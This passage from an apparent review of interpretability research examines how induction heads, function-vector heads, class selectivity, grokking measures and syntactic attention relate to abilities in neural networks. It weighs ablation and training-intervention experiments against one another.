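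An outside replication by Redwood Research tested the mechanism more directly. In a comment published by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis reported that his team had replaced an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with a rule that attends to exact matches and otherwise to the first token. This recovered about 65% of the increase in loss caused by ablating the head. Matching on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The usual description of induction heads thus accounts for most, but not all, of what this head did.

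The 2022 paper grades its own evidence, separating the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning from the claim that they account for most of it:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Contribute most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

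Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their large models, so their case for those models rested on the shared timing, similarity to the small models, and a few striking examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a head that copied random sequences also attended to the right words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type in a sorting puzzle. They therefore suggested that induction heads can also match more loosely, by meaning instead of by exact token. They judged that this evidence established only plausibility.

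### Function-vector heads

In 2023, two groups found another kind of head that matters for learning from examples. Its output encodes the task, such as "give the opposite", and adding that output to a run without useful examples can make the model perform the task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

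They identified function-vector heads by activation patching. For each task, they averaged a head's output $a$ over prompts with correct examples to get $\bar a$. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "small", and patched in the average. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer $y$,

$$S_{\text{FV}}(a) = p\big(y \mid \tilde x,\; a := \bar a\big) - p\big(y \mid \tilde x\big),$$

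where $\tilde x$ is the shuffled prompt.

In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score did not overlap with the top 2% by induction score, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores were still related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Ablating induction heads could therefore impair in-context learning by removing some heads that also carry function vectors.

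Yin and Steinhardt first ablated heads without allowing for the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. Removing induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, which agrees with earlier studies. Next, when ablating one type of head, they spared any that ranked in the top 2% for the other type. In models above a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. In the smallest model, the two ablations lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

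Results for the token-loss difference were nearly the opposite. In models above 345 million parameters, it depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though less so as models grew. The 2022 and 2025 ablations are compatible because they measured different abilities.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their causal effect on few-shot answers, but chose induction heads for their attention on random text. Heads selected by intervening on one set of few-shot tasks are more likely to matter on another set, even though the test tasks were separate. The exclusion rule also doesn't show which function matters in a head that performs both. Still, if pure induction heads were the main mechanism of few-shot learning in these models, removing up to a fifth of all heads, chosen by induction score, should have harmed few-shot performance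 more.

How much a model relies on induction heads also seems to depend on its design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applied the same kind of exclusion to models that gain layers during training or reuse the same layers. Ablating larger shares of the induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in these models than in an ordinary one.

### Heads that begin as induction heads

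Induction heads and function-vector heads could still be connected in training. Across eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. No head made the opposite transition. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, well before function-vector scores rose sharply.

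One explanation is that models learn induction first and replace it once they have a better mechanism. Another is that some heads implement both mechanisms, and their attention on random text looks less like induction as the function-vector mechanism becomes dominant. Yin and Steinhardt favor the first explanation, partly because heads with no sign of induction matter so much for few-shot accuracy. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so induction can't be a necessary stage for every head. Yin and Steinhardt call both explanations conjectures and suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form.

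### Why the jump is sudden

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, had already intervened on the training of a small model. Their two-layer transformer received two handwritten characters, each followed by a random label, and then had to label a repeat of one of them. Accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time because the model had learned to pick one of the two labels in its context but not how to tell which was correct. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

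Ablating one head at a time would have given a misleading picture of the trained model. Removing the strongest of the eight second-layer heads reduced accuracy only to about 98%, so the other seven together could do nearly the whole task without it. Removing any other single head had almost no effect. When Singh and colleagues kept only the strongest head, accuracy was also about 98%.

To study how the heads form, they used clamping. At every step of training, they fixed chosen activations at the values that a finished mechanism would produce, and let the rest of the network learn around them. A simplified example shows why this is informative. Suppose a model must make the product of three numbers equal 1, with loss

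$$L = \tfrac12(1 - abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (1-abc)\,bc.$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, the push on $a$ is only about 0.01, because changing $a$ has little effect on the loss until $b$ and $c$ have grown. The loss therefore falls slowly at first and then suddenly. If the researcher clamps $b$ and $c$ at 1, the push on $a$ is 0.9 from the start, and the loss falls smoothly.

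The transformer behaved similarly. Supplying perfect attention to the previous token barely changed the jump. Supplying the first layer's whole contribution shortened it from 200,000 iterations to about 75,000. Supplying everything except the final copying step removed the jump, and the loss fell smoothly. The researchers conclude that an induction head needs three parts: one that passes on the previous token, one that finds the match, and one that copies the label. More kinds of character delayed the matching part, and more labels delayed the copying part.

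Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied an even simpler model in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They proved that, under idealised conditions, training could change its weights in only 19 independent ways, and found that three of these made up the induction head. When they trained only those three and froze the other 16 at zero, the loss dropped in nearly the same way as when they trained all 19, but slightly sooner.

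These experiments show that forming an induction head can produce a sudden gain in ability, and they explain why the gain is sudden. They can't show what happens in language models, because in both tasks the model has to retrieve the right answer from the prompt, and an induction head is the natural solution to such a task. Other tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word or the capital of a country, require an answer that the prompt doesn't contain.

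### Extra copying practice at equal compute

If induction heads drive in-context learning, training that strengthens them might improve in-context learning. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by inserting copying exercises into ordinary training text. Each exercise was a run of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. Other versions reversed the second run or chose its direction by a coin flip. The chance of inserting an exercise before each natural passage started at 50% and fell steadily to zero. All models of a given size trained with the same amount of compute, so the exercises replaced some natural text.

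Models of 130 and 500 million parameters trained with the exercises had slightly more induction heads, and these appeared in earlier layers. Few-shot performance on 14 standard benchmarks hardly changed. The best version with the exercises scored 22.5% against 22.7% for natural text at 130 million parameters, 23.9% against 23.6% at 500 million, and 24.3% against 24.2% at a billion. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the billion-parameter model trained on natural text was clearly best.

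Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, with a minimum of one. No layer had more than 24 heads, so they removed one per layer, or 4% to 8% of all heads. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the simpler tasks.

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | Copying exercises: induction heads removed | Copying exercises: random heads removed |
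|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

In all these comparisons, and in those for the other two versions, removing induction heads did more damage than removing the same number of random heads, so by that standard the heads are load-bearing. Sabry and Belz also conclude that natural text makes them more load-bearing than the exercises do, since the drops are larger. Their data support this less clearly. Subtracting the effect of removing random heads reverses the order for the middle-sized model, which then loses 10.4 points with natural text and 14.1 with the exercises. A gain of 17% from removing random heads also suggests that the measurements are noisy.

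The billion-parameter result is also weaker evidence against the 2022 proposal than it appears, because the exercises failed to strengthen the signature at that size. The model trained on natural text had higher early peaks in its induction scores, and 12 heads with a positive score compared with six. It also performed better, so the stronger signature still accompanied the stronger ability. The evidence that a stronger signature brings no gain comes from the two smaller sizes. At those sizes, the harm from losing natural text may have offset the benefit of the exercises, since they raised perplexity from 21.8 to 25.8 at the smallest size and from 16.0 to 17.9 at the middle one.

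### Training without credit for copying

The most direct test of the stepping-stone idea is to stop induction heads from forming and see what else fails to develop. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, first tried to suppress the heads directly. They added the prefix-matching score to the training loss, which penalised the attention pattern. The score fell, but the model still learned to copy, by reading the same information from a neighbouring position. When they reset heads whose scores had risen too high, the model formed about three times as many. These failures show that a network can copy without the usual attention pattern, so a low prefix-matching score does not rule out copying.

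They then changed what training rewards. Their method, Hapax, ignores the model's error on any token that it could have predicted by copying. The ignored positions are

$$\mathcal M = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i \text{ with } 1 < i < j \,\}.$$

Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one with Hapax, which left the predictions at 31.7% of positions out of the training loss. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, the Hapax model still gets the name as input the second time, but its prediction of "Dursley" after "Mrs" doesn't count toward the loss.

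Ignoring nearly a third of the text could weaken any ability. As a control, the researchers trained another model for 5,000 steps while ignoring the same number of positions in each text, chosen at random. They then tested all three on repeating random sequences:

| Training | Copying accuracy at step 5,000 | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random positions ignored | 93.5% | 2.70 |
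| Copyable positions ignored (Hapax) | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The loss of copying therefore results from which positions Hapax excludes, not how many. The jump reported in 2022 also disappeared. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads rose suddenly to a prefix-matching score above 0.8. With Hapax, only one head reached that score, and it took 1,800 steps. The token-loss difference never rose and later became negative.

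If the jump had marked the start of in-context learning in general, the Hapax model should have learned poorly from examples. The researchers tested it on 34 abstractive tasks, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of copying one, with five examples in each prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears in the examples. They therefore ran a second test using only examples whose answers differed from the correct one.

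| Tasks | Ordinary, standard test | Hapax, standard test | Ordinary, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
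| **All 34** | **20.6%** | **19.5%** | **15.1%** | **22.1%** |

Overall, the Hapax model did about as well as the ordinary one on the standard test and better on the test that excluded the right answer. On the latter, 26 of the 28 tasks with a significant difference favoured Hapax. Function-vector heads still formed, and ablating them still hurt performance.

Repeating labels from the prompt raises a model's score on the standard test and lowers it on the other, in which the examples never show the right label. When classifying the sentiment of a passage, the ordinary model scored 64.6% on the standard test and 2.7% on the other. The 12 tasks on word forms, word meanings and translation are better evidence, because the right answer seldom appears in the examples and the two tests' results agree. Hapax did better on average in both groups.

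That advantage may not mean that the Hapax model learned these tasks better. Hapax ignores a repeated pair when copying would have been right, but still counts the error when copying would have been wrong. It therefore trains the model not to copy, rather than just removing the incentive to copy. Six of the model's ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model. A model that suppresses copying in this way will make fewer mistakes by repeating words from the examples. The safer conclusion is that the Hapax model learned the tasks at least as well without the jump.

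Copying and other forms of in-context learning also developed at different times. In two further runs of ordinary training, the token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600, or about 3.4 billion tokens, within the window Olsson and colleagues had identified. Accuracy on abstractive tasks with the answer excluded stayed below 3% until step 3,000, then rose at about the same time with and without Hapax. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the token-loss difference using only positions that copying couldn't predict, even the ordinary model showed no sudden jump.

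### Replies to the Hapax result

One reply is that Hapax leaves some induction heads in place. By the end of training, its copying accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's, so it had evidently regained some copying since step 5,000. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a single head was enough to do nearly the whole task. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* also found a form of compensation in Pythia-160M, where some heads' induction scores rose as others' fell.

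Şahin and colleagues suggest that the remaining heads may pick up previous-token information by chance, since models have other uses for the earlier heads that record it. To test this, they patched the output of a layer containing a previous-token head into an untrained network. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect is small, but it suggests that some of the pattern can arise without any training to copy.

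A stricter version of Hapax also ignored positions where the model could copy a similar token instead of an identical one. This reduced copying by 89%. The model still named 29.1% of capitals correctly, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary model, and it was better at translation. But its average over all 34 tasks fell to 10.9% on the standard test, about half the ordinary model's score, and to 12.8% with the answer excluded. The fall might mean that abstractive learning needs some induction, but it could just as well be due to ignoring 52.5% of the training text, some of it useful for other reasons. Training a model with 52.5% of positions ignored at random could have separated these explanations, but the researchers ran their random control only for the milder version.

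The main comparison also relied on one random seed. The two further seeds reduce this concern because they showed the same patterns, although they were run on different hardware and at a different numerical precision. The result was clearer in a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters than in the original pair. Hapax scored 25.2% on the standard test, against 23.0% for the other model, and 30.3% against 18.4% with the answer excluded.

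Defenders of induction heads can also point to tasks whose answers are in the prompt. When asked to pick the first of three words, the ordinary billion-parameter model was right 94.9% of the time and the Hapax model 19.1%. Hapax did worse on all but one of the copying tasks that showed a significant difference. These results support the 2022 proposal for a large class of useful behaviour, since quoting a document or reusing a name from earlier in a conversation also requires copying from the prompt.

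The hardest reply to answer is that some heads may match tokens by meaning, the looser matching that Olsson and colleagues described. Such a head could help with translation or opposites, and the basic version of Hapax removes only exact repeats from the training signal. The head might also score poorly on random tokens, which have no meaning to match, so the prefix-matching score could miss the heads that would support the proposal. Only the stricter version of Hapax addresses this possibility, and its results are mixed.

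### What remains of the 2022 hypothesis

In small attention-only models, ablation, clamping and training only the induction head's weights all support the hypothesis for tasks where the answer is in the context.

In larger models, the evidence linking induction heads to the jump in the token-loss difference is stronger than it was in 2022. When Hapax removed the incentive to copy, the jump disappeared. The jump is now interpreted as the point at which a model learns to copy. Natural text repeats itself so often that copying alone makes later tokens much easier to predict. It is less clear how much of the token-loss difference comes from induction heads in the largest models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for these models, and Yin and Steinhardt measured the effect of ablations on this score only in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

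The broader claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning of every kind no longer has good support. Few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters depends mainly on function-vector heads. In models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, abstractive learning also developed without the jump. Only weaker forms of the stepping-stone idea remain plausible. In an ordinary model, some induction heads may still become function-vector heads, but the model doesn't need a sudden increase in induction heads to acquire them.

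The history partly supports each view of the evidence. The prefix-matching score was a good guide to copying in ordinary training, as people who rely on diagnostics would expect, but a poor one once training penalised it. Ablations identified what finished models use, but testing whether one ability had to come before another required experiments on training. The assumption that failed was that a model's gain between tokens 50 and 500 represents its general ability to learn from context. Olsson and colleagues had openly stated their definition and its drawback, which made this weak point much easier for later researchers to find.

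## Changing training to test a diagnostic

A measurement that rises along with an ability may track what drives the learning, but ablating parts of the trained network can't test this. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation removes a neuron from a network whose other parts developed with that neuron in place. The result therefore can't show whether the network had to learn what the neuron does.

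Removing a structure from the finished network can lead us to underestimate or overestimate its importance. A structure may matter only early in training, so that removing it at the end has no effect. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a structure may also lose its function but remain so entangled with other parts that removing it still does damage.

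### Pushing a quantity or holding it still

To find out whether a quantity drives an ability, a researcher has to change it while the network is still learning. One design pushes the quantity up or down and watches the ability. Researchers usually do this by adding a term to the training loss,

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda Q,$$

where $Q$ is the quantity, calculated afresh at each step. Training lowers $L$, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes $Q$ down and a negative one pushes it up. The other design holds the quantity at a fixed value and watches whether the ability still develops. The clamping experiments on induction heads held activations fixed in this way, while Hapax and the added copying exercises pushed on copying through the loss and the data.

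| Intervention | If the quantity drives the ability | If it only accompanies the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Push it up early | The ability arrives sooner | The ability arrives at the usual time |
| Hold it at its starting value | The ability arrives late or never | The ability arrives at the usual time |

The main difficulty is that researchers cannot change only $Q$, because a penalty acts on the network's weights, and the weights that produce $Q$ usually do other things too. In the recipe example, suppose the researcher penalises the head's attention to the word after the earlier "flour", and accuracy on repeated lists falls. This may be because the model depended on that attention pattern, but the penalty may also have disrupted another function of the head or disturbed training in general.

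The result is easier to interpret if the ability develops despite the penalty. If the quantity stayed low, the ability doesn't depend on it, whatever else the penalty did. The researcher only has to check that the network hasn't formed the same structure in a way that the measurement misses.

### Class selectivity in image networks

Researchers who study image classifiers have often looked for units that respond mainly to one class of picture, such as dogs. (A unit is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, the grid of activations that one filter produces.) Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this with a selectivity index,

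$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class it responds to most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activity for all the others. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds only to dogs scores 1.

They then ablated units one at a time. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation.

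Selectivity was therefore a poor guide to which units a trained network relies on. Leavitt and Morcos then asked whether networks need to learn selectivity at all. They used average selectivity as $Q$, excluding the output layer because it has to be selective, and trained 20 networks at each strength of push.

In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet photographs, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy was back at its original level at a selectivity of 0.12, and reductions below about 0.10 did increasing harm. A 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when selectivity fell to a twentieth of its usual value. Pushing selectivity up reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet at every strength tested, to about 25% at strength 5.

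A network could avoid the penalty by spreading selectivity across units, so that a weighted sum of units responds more strongly to dogs even though no single unit does. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective weighted sums. These sums remained more selective than single units, but they also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the penalty had evidently reduced selectivity and not just moved it from single units to combinations of units.

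Accuracy didn't fall when training reduced selectivity, which is good evidence that these networks don't need their usual level of it. It is less clear why accuracy rose by two points, since penalties unrelated to selectivity can also reduce overfitting. Networks did badly when a penalty forced selectivity above its usual level, but this doesn't show that the usual level is harmful.

### A brief early role

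Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that the effect of penalizing selectivity depends on when the penalty begins. They trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photograph. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and fell back over the next few. A strong penalty on selectivity in these layers lowered accuracy markedly if it began with training, but only slightly if it began after one epoch or later.

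Ablating units in the finished network would not have revealed this early role. In the same layers, removing the most selective units at the end of training did less damage than removing random ones.

The size of the penalty is a possible confound. The researchers multiplied average selectivity by 20, so a selectivity of 0.35 would add 7 to the loss. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a loss of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, so at the start the penalty could be as large as the task loss. But selectivity was near its peak after one epoch, and a penalty introduced then did little harm, so size alone probably doesn't explain the harm from an earlier start. With a multiplier of 1, even a penalty applied from the beginning made little difference, consistent with the earlier study.

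Missing the early rise in selectivity delays learning but doesn't seem to do permanent damage. In a follow-up, Ranadive and colleagues lifted the penalty after the first few epochs, and the network slowly recovered over 20 or more epochs. They call the early selectivity critical to successful training, but this result suggests a weaker claim.

### Ablations plotted over time

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking, the late jump from memorising to generalising, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but took around 10,000 epochs to generalise to the rest.

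They worked out how the finished network finds the answer. It places each number on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the score of a candidate answer $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where $k$ takes just five values, the key frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 if $c$ is the right answer. At any one frequency, some wrong answers also give a cosine above 0.99, but these differ between frequencies, so the sum singles out the right answer.

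Ablations supported this account. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the waves at the key frequencies in the output scores, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the corresponding directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing.

They then repeated two ablations of the output scores throughout training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies are kept, so it falls as the general method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to rely on the general method even for pairs it had memorised.

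| Epochs | Phase | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Falls | High | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Each point on these curves is the result of an intervention, so the curves give causal evidence even though they look like diagnostics. At epoch 5,000, the excluded loss shows that the network's answers to the training pairs already depend on the general method, although the test loss gives no sign of it.

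The curves don't show what made the circuit form, so Nanda and colleagues changed the training to find out. Networks trained with less weight decay took much longer to generalise, and those trained without weight decay or some other regulariser didn't generalise at all. The researchers infer that weight decay favours the general method because that method needs smaller weights than memorisation does. This is plausible, although weight decay is a very unselective intervention because it acts on every weight in the network.

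Both measures can also be computed only after training, because the key frequencies come from the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will happen. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the measures to composition in mathematical groups, where restricted loss again starts to fall before the jump. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies them to a task whose correct rule is a fixed checkerboard pattern, so a researcher can separate the rule from the rest of the output without first reverse-engineering a trained network.

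### Mixing examples to delay grokking

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, track grokking with a measure that doesn't require knowing the network's method. Like RankMe, it estimates how evenly activations spread over the available directions. The researcher takes the activations just before the output layer, finds the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, and converts these into shares $p_1, \ldots, p_d$. The normalised spectral entropy is

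$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_k \log p_k,$$

which is 1 if the activations vary equally in all $d$ directions and 0 if they vary in only one.

In ten small transformers learning modular addition, the entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when the network generalised. In all ten runs, the entropy dropped sharply before generalisation, by an average of 1,020 steps. The paper reports that the entropy also crossed 0.609 before generalisation in every run, but its numbers contradict this. In one run the entropy was still 0.654 at generalisation, and since it declines steadily, it can't have crossed 0.609 by then.

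To test whether the collapse drives generalisation, Truong and colleagues tried to prevent it. At every training step, they replaced each example's activation vector $z_i$ with a mixture that included a little of another example from the same batch:

$$\tilde z_i = 0.9\,z_i + 0.1\,z_{\sigma(i)}.$$

Mixing might also change the size (norm) of the weights, which others have proposed as the cause of grokking. To control for this, the researchers ran a norm-matched experiment in which they kept mixing but rescaled the weights so that their norm followed the same path as in ordinary training.

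| Condition | Runs that generalised | Average step | p-value against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 | |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 | 0.044 |
| Mixing with matched norm | 28 of 30 | 22,664 | 0.00005 |

Mixing delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps, or by about 8,300 when the weight norm was matched, so a change in norm can't explain the delay. The longer delay isn't necessarily better evidence about entropy, because constantly rescaling the weights is also an intervention. Rescaling the weights in runs without mixing would show how much of the delay the rescaling causes.

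Truong and colleagues called this evidence "causal" in earlier versions of their paper and now call it "interventional". They explain that mixing may also change gradient flow, the optimiser's running averages or the behaviour of attention, none of which they measured. In their view, a fully causal claim would require randomised changes to the entropy with all such factors controlled. But in one proposition they still call the collapse the "primary causal driver" of generalisation.

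There is a further reason for caution, which is that mixing has no direct effect on the entropy. If an example and its partner are independent draws with covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\text{Cov}(\tilde z) = (0.9^2 + 0.1^2)\,\Sigma = 0.82\,\Sigma.$$

Every eigenvalue shrinks by 18%, so their shares and the entropy stay the same. Mixing can change the entropy only by changing what the network learns. Adding part of another example to each one probably makes the task harder, and slower learning could delay both the collapse and generalisation. Adding the entropy to the training loss would be a more direct test.

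Other results in the paper also count against a simple causal link between low entropy and generalisation. It reports that mixing kept the entropy from collapsing below the threshold, yet all ten of those runs generalised. If the entropy stayed above the threshold in every run, the network doesn't need to cross it to generalise. Low entropy isn't sufficient either, because in a network without attention the entropy fell to 0.15 but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

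### Promoting and suppressing syntactic attention

Chen and colleagues changed the training of BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words, both to raise and to lower a diagnostic. Some of BERT's attention heads learn to attend to a word's grammatical neighbours, such as the object of a verb. The researchers call this syntactic attention structure and measure it by how accurately they can infer a sentence's grammar from the attention. In ordinary training, it rose abruptly at the start of a steep drop in loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards the model improved on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in each of many closely matched pairs.

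The order suggests that the structure supports the ability, but comparisons between training runs did not. Across random seeds, models with more of the structure were no better at language. The researchers therefore added a term to the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{task}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of general language tasks.

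| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The suppressed models never showed the sudden gain in grammar, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammatical abilities. "Necessary" seems too strong, because the suppressed models still had about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5 on BLiMP. The researchers themselves say that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities.

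Suppression also raised the loss and lowered the GLUE score, so the drop in grammatical ability may partly reflect general damage to the model. A good control would penalise attention between the same number of word pairs, equally far apart but with no direct grammatical link. If the BLiMP score fell less under that penalty, the evidence that syntactic attention supports grammatical ability would be much stronger.

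Promoting the structure didn't improve grammar and made the model worse at everything else in the table. A developer who took the structure as a sign of progress and trained the model to increase it would have ended up with a worse model.

The effect of suppression also depended on when it ended. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual, and the loss at step 100,000 was slightly lower, though this advantage faded in longer runs. At around step 6,000, the suppressed model began to learn an alternative strategy. If the penalty continued past that point, the sudden rise in the structure never occurred. Models performed worst when the penalty ended during the transition to the alternative strategy. An experiment with only one schedule could therefore have suggested either that suppression helps or that it does lasting harm.

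### Drawing out an ability one checkpoint early

Retraining takes a lot of compute, but saved checkpoints allow a test that takes less. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. For a given prompt, such as a sequence of numbers that starts to repeat, they found the first checkpoint at which the model's top choice was right. Larger models reached this point earlier on average, and some of the smallest never did. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints.

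The researchers then asked whether new attention patterns were enough to explain the jump:

1. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and saved the attention pattern of every head.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, imposing the saved pattern on one head at a time.
3. They selected the 16 heads for which this most increased the probability of the right answer.
4. They imposed the saved patterns on the selected heads together.

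This recovered most of the improvement, so the ability appeared one checkpoint early. Using fewer heads recovered less. On the repeated sequence, the model needed both a head that attends to the previous token and a head that copies. The earlier checkpoint's weights could evidently already use the information once attention delivered it. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning where to attend is the bottleneck.

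On a copying task, though, the attention pattern nearly specifies the answer. If the answer is "9", a head that copies whatever it attends to will produce "9" once a researcher makes it attend to that token. The researchers also selected the heads on the same prompt they were testing, so it would help to repeat the test on new prompts, with random sets of 16 heads for comparison.

They also intervened on training in an artificial task. A one-layer transformer is given 16 random bits and trained to output 16 more, each indicating whether a particular set of three input bits contains an odd number of 1s. In ordinary training, the loss stays flat for long periods and drops suddenly each time the model learns which three inputs determine one of the outputs. When the researchers raised the attention scores of the correct inputs, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

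There are 560 ways to choose three inputs out of 16, and with the added scores the model doesn't have to search through them. The experiment shows convincingly that the search is what takes the time in this task. Researchers can't easily repeat the experiment with ordinary text, which has no single correct attention pattern to supply.

### One patch with opposite effects

A component's role can change during training, so results from patching the last checkpoint may not apply to earlier ones. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) show this in *Copying Before Suppression* with the name task, in which a model should choose "Mary" over the repeated "John". Early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name. Pythia-160M chose the right name only 31.7% of the time at step 2,000, but later reached near-perfect accuracy. Its loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period, so the loss did not reveal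 the problem. Accuracy also dropped below 50% in nine further runs with different seeds or data orders.

Dahiya and Blondin patched the residual stream over several layers at the second "John", using its values from a prompt that has a new name in that position. They compared this with inserting a random vector of the same length. The table shows the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in Pythia-160M.

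| Checkpoint | No patch | Patch from the other prompt | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.753 | +0.200 | +0.167 |
| End of training | +3.790 | −0.333 | −0.336 |

The same patch improves the model's preference at step 2,000 and destroys it at the end of training. A random vector does almost the same, so the effect comes from losing the original information rather than from the new name. At other positions, such as the first "John", random vectors have large effects that never change sign.

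Two groups of components explain the change. At step 2,000, a set of heads already copies the repeated name to the output, but the head that most strongly suppresses this name in the finished model puts less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". By step 3,000, as accuracy recovers, that share has risen to 85%.

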